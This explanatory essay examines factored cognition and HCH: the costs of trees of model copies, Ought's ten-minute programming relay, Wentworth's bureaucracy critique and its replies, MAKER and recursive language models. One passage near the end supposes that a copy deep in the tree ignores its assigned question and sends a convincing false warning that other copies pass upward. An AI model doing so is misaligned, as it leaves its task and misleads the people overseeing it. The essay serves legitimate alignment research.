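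HCH produces an answer only if the questions get easier as they are passed down. The process can end if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest, but not if he passes every question on unchanged. To prove a theorem, for example, he might ask for three lemmas and combine their proofs. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a similar process for language models, in which a model can write a sub-question that opens a new context, and only the answer returns to the old one. The result is undefined if any of these contexts never returns an answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the contexts as a stack in which the running model sees only the top one.

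### The four costs in a tree

Suppose every member of such a tree is a copy of one model, each can ask ten sub-questions, and there are three levels below the top. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies.

The copies all have the same general skills, so nobody has to explain what a database is. But a copy knows nothing about the project except what its question contains, so each question has to include all the background the answerer needs. Repeating 5,000 tokens of background in all 1,110 questions costs about $55 at the prices used earlier and takes almost no time. Choosing those 5,000 tokens is harder, because the asker may not know what the answerer will need, and in the basic form of HCH the answerer can't ask the asker for clarification. Christiano has also considered a stronger form with pointers, which are references to material that the answerer can open.

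The copies' mental models can differ because no copy sees the whole project and copies in different branches never communicate. The top copy can have every question repeat its conventions. But if two branches make incompatible choices about something the top copy didn't foresee, summaries can leave out the conflict, as they can in a reporting tree.

Each copy needs little communication, because it reads only one question and at most ten answers, however large the tree is. The partitioning limit depends on the problem. If each copy thinks for ten minutes and asks all its questions at once, the tree can finish in 40 minutes. If every question depends on the previous answer, the 1,111 turns run one after another, which takes nearly eight days.

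A commenter asked Christiano what people could achieve if each had one day and could pass ten questions to others, in a tree ten levels deep. He guessed that they could go roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that most people weren't so optimistic. The people in such a tree would spend a total of 1.1 billion days thinking, or about three million years. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. This objection is weaker for copies of a current model, because they already know calculus. It still applies to a theory that nobody has written down yet, since each copy would have to learn the theory from its question before using it.

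### Two questions about one map

Nine countries surround a lake, and each borders only the two countries beside it. The top copy has to count how many of them have more than ten million inhabitants. It assigns three neighbouring countries to each of three copies. These copies can do their counts without being told about the lake, and the top copy then adds the counts together.

Now the top copy asks whether two colours are enough to colour the map so that no neighbours match. Each of the three copies colours its own stretch red, blue, red and correctly reports that two colours are enough. The top copy concludes from these three correct answers that two colours are enough for the whole map, which is wrong because the colours have to alternate around the lake and nine is an odd number.

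The top copy can solve the problem by instead asking each of the three copies, "If the first country in your stretch is red, what colour must the last one be?" All three answer "red", so each stretch begins and ends with the same colour. If the first stretch begins and ends in red, the second must begin and end in blue, and the third in red. But the third stretch also borders the first, so two red countries touch. Each of the three copies still sees only three countries, and a one-word answer from each is enough. But the top copy had to know that the ends of the stretches mattered, and it could learn that only by considering the whole ring.

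Splitting a map gives each copy a smaller part, but on more complicated maps even the right question can have a very long answer. Suppose three colours are available and one copy's piece has 20 countries around its edge, each touching the next. There are just over a million ways to colour that edge, and the top copy may need to know which of them the interior allows to be sure of combining the pieces correctly.

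### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought first tested factored cognition on people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from September to November 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player then took over, and so on until somebody computed the right answer or the chain stopped.

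The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours altogether, which is only 288 turns, or an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so many of the unsolved problems may not have received enough work. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that the relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. They didn't run a rigorous comparison with people working alone.

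The individual chains are more informative. On one problem, players built on each other's work and had the answer after three attempts. On another, the answer was still off by 0.00000001 after 13 attempts. The longest chain had 41 players, and a bug in a single line of code was never fixed. The program was too complicated for a newcomer to find the bug in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A player could do that well without understanding the original problem. Some players began to label their notes so that later players would know what to skip.

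Unlike HCH, the relay was a chain, and every player could see the original problem and all the notes. In 2019, Ought moved on to experiments with trees, using software called Mosaic that showed people only their own sub-task. In a later experiment, each participant judged one step of an argument about a movie review without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some invalid arguments this way, because some of the steps were implausible even in isolation.

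### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks everyday experience with companies shows that people can't factor most problems well. In a 2022 essay, which he presented as a one-sided rant, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders expect it to work better than a real bureaucracy because all its members want to help, but Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats do too. He thinks organisations fail largely because coordination and good interfaces are scarce, and good intentions don't supply either.

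He also cites the relay, relying on a participant's account in which the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work, until one person ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This account matches the official write-up only in part, although Wentworth says it basically matches. Goldhaber and Evans also report chains in which players made cumulative progress, and they say the experiment can't show that the relay is much less efficient.

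In another of Wentworth's examples, a business owner knows what a contract is for but needs a lawyer to write it. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two of them would together. He says businesses have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no good general solution.

Wentworth grants that some problems factor well, and cites assembly lines as an example. But researchers who rely on factoring to make AI safe would need it to work for every sub-problem, and he thinks a single exception could ruin the plan. If a hundred sub-problems each had an independent 99% chance of factoring well, there would be about a 37% chance that all of them did.

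A commenter who had worked on many hardware teams agreed. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only by explaining things to each other constantly until their knowledge overlapped. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers wouldn't have found. The commenter expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

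### The replies

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pointed out that HCH, unlike a company, has members who share the same values and cost so little that it can add coordinators freely. He noted that standard economic explanations of inefficient organisations depend on people having different interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though hardly anyone played politics. Dai remained sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth hadn't shown why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

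Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that a team of copies needs to work out its methods only once. A human organisation has to train each member in an elaborate procedure, which takes effort in proportion to the organisation's size, whereas a developer can give the procedure to every copy at once. Wentworth agreed, but thought that researchers should then make such procedures central to their proposals and test them. The results from Avalon-M1, where training improved teamwork, support Shah's point.

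Shah also mentioned the size of the proposed trees. After 100 rounds of training in which each copy can ask two sub-questions, the final model approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth saw no reason for optimism in this because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. The argument also holds only if each round of training preserves what the larger team could do.

But Shah wasn't optimistic about the relay itself. Before anyone had played it, he predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or about 1,500 turns. He wrote that explaining things is hard even between two copies of himself when only one knows the answer. These copies have the same θ and different c in the notation of the first section, so his prediction doesn't depend on human differences in skill or motive. He thought 30-minute turns would have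 worked much better.

Christiano told Wentworth in 2019 that he would return to more foundational research if Ought's experiments failed, and according to Wentworth he later did. In a later discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans, Christiano wrote that splitting up tasks was still a core part of the default approach at all the leading laboratories. He thought his own scheme was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major new ideas, but he saw little sign that its theoretical problems would matter in practice for modestly superhuman systems.

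### Which human evidence applies to copies?

| Observation about people | Does it apply to copies? |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the notes can take a whole ten-minute turn | Hardly. Ten pages are about 7,000 tokens, which take a copy half a second |
| A specialist lacks other people's expertise | Not for general knowledge such as contract law, but a copy still doesn't know what the client wants |
| Inexperienced players have no agreed method | Only until a developer writes or trains one |
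| Notes don't show what to do next, so people repeat work | Yes |
| One player solves the whole problem alone | No, because no copy is more talented than the rest |
| Nobody finds the bug in a long chain | Yes, if the program is too large for one context or the copies share a blind spot |

The table doesn't favour copies in every row. In the account Wentworth heard, problems often got solved only because of the talented player. If a problem is too hard for one copy to solve in a single turn, a fresh copy will do little better except by chance. The contract example is weaker for copies, since every copy knows both law and programming, but the laser example still applies to any project too large for one context window. For a smaller project, the laser example is a reason to use a single copy.

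*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* describes a similar handover in crowdsourced programming, where workers continue or revise partly finished code according to their own plans. Copies would probably make more similar plans than these workers do, but only if the notes included the earlier worker's reasons for choosing an approach.

Wentworth's worry about persuasive mistakes may apply more strongly to copies than to people. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and instead return an urgent warning to the person at the top about something else. If the warning is convincing, each reader may pass it on, even if it is false and everyone means well. If three readers each have an independent 50% chance of falling for it, the chance that it gets past all three is 12.5%. But three copies of one model may all fall for the same argument, which could raise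 that chance to nearly 50%.

### A million steps without an error

Recent experiments with language models show that small pieces can work very well when each one needs little context. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) introduces a system called MAKER and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with no disk placed on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gives each agent a single move and shows it only the overall strategy and the current position of the disks. The system completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

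A small context alone wouldn't have been enough. An agent that makes the right move 99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million right moves in a row. MAKER therefore asks several agents for each move and accepts one only when it is a set number of votes ahead of the alternatives. It also discards answers that show signs of confusion. If errors are independent and all wrong votes go to the same move, the chance of accepting a wrong move is

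1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k),

where p is the chance that one vote is right and k is the required lead. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, this is about one in a million, so the chance of a perfect run is 34%. With k = 4, it rises to 99%. The result also depends on the puzzle having no positions that mislead most of the agents.

The run differs sharply from Ought's 41-player chain because 32 bits are enough to record the position of every disk in the Towers of Hanoi, and once the position is known, the earlier moves don't matter. A half-finished program has no such short description. The researchers also supplied the strategy in every prompt, so the agents never had to work out how to divide the problem. MAKER shows that the number of steps is not an obstacle in itself, but it doesn't test the part of factored cognition that Wentworth considers hopeless.

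### A model that calls itself on slices of a text

A second line of work leaves the division of the material to the model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps a long text outside the model's context window and lets the model write programs to search it, split it and call itself on the pieces. This method handled inputs more than ten times as long as the window. With GPT-5, its median gain across four long-context tasks was 26% over compaction and 13% over Claude Code, at similar cost. The median gain was 130% over CodeAct with sub-calls, so sub-calls alone don't explain the improvement.

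Unlike Hugh, the copy at the top can run a program over the whole text. On the map, it could count the countries itself before deciding what to ask. This gives it a limited global view, because a program can count or match words across a million pages but can't detect whether two differently worded passages contradict each other.

These results come from a tree with one level of sub-calls, which couldn't divide their questions further. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and allowed more levels. With deeper recursion, the models made redundant calls, used far more tokens, took much longer and sometimes stopped following the required format. Christiano's guess about general relativity assumed ten levels, so this result is discouraging for HCH with models that have had no practice at it.

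Training seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to work this way, and it beat the original model by a median of 28%. Results also depend on the task, even for much stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had mixed results on LongHarness Bench.

### Would sharing files and messages be better?

Wentworth wrote that copying could change a great deal, but that "HCH seems like a really terrible way to organize those copies." He expected copies of himself to do well as something like a society, with public forums, rewards for solving problems, and small teams that work closely together. That arrangement is closer than HCH to the AI teams in the previous section, whose members share files and open one another's contexts.

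Sharing avoids some waste that a strict tree can't. If 200 brances need the same lemma and each proof takes 10,000 tokens, the tree uses two million tokens on it, because no branch can see the others' work. With a shared file, one copy can prove the lemma and the others can look it up. Sharing also makes it less important to ask the right question in advance. If the three copies colouring the map could see each other's work, the last one would find the two red countries when it reached the border. But the copies would have to colour their stretches in order or go back and correct them.

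Isolation is still better for checking, as with MAKER's separate votes, so a large project probably needs both arrangements.

Safety researchers have another reason to prefer the strict tree. Ought wanted the messages between workers in plain language so that a person could inspect them. If a copy knows only its question and the answers it received, a person can check its work by reading those few pages. If it can also read a shared folder, its answer may depend on anything the other copies have written there.
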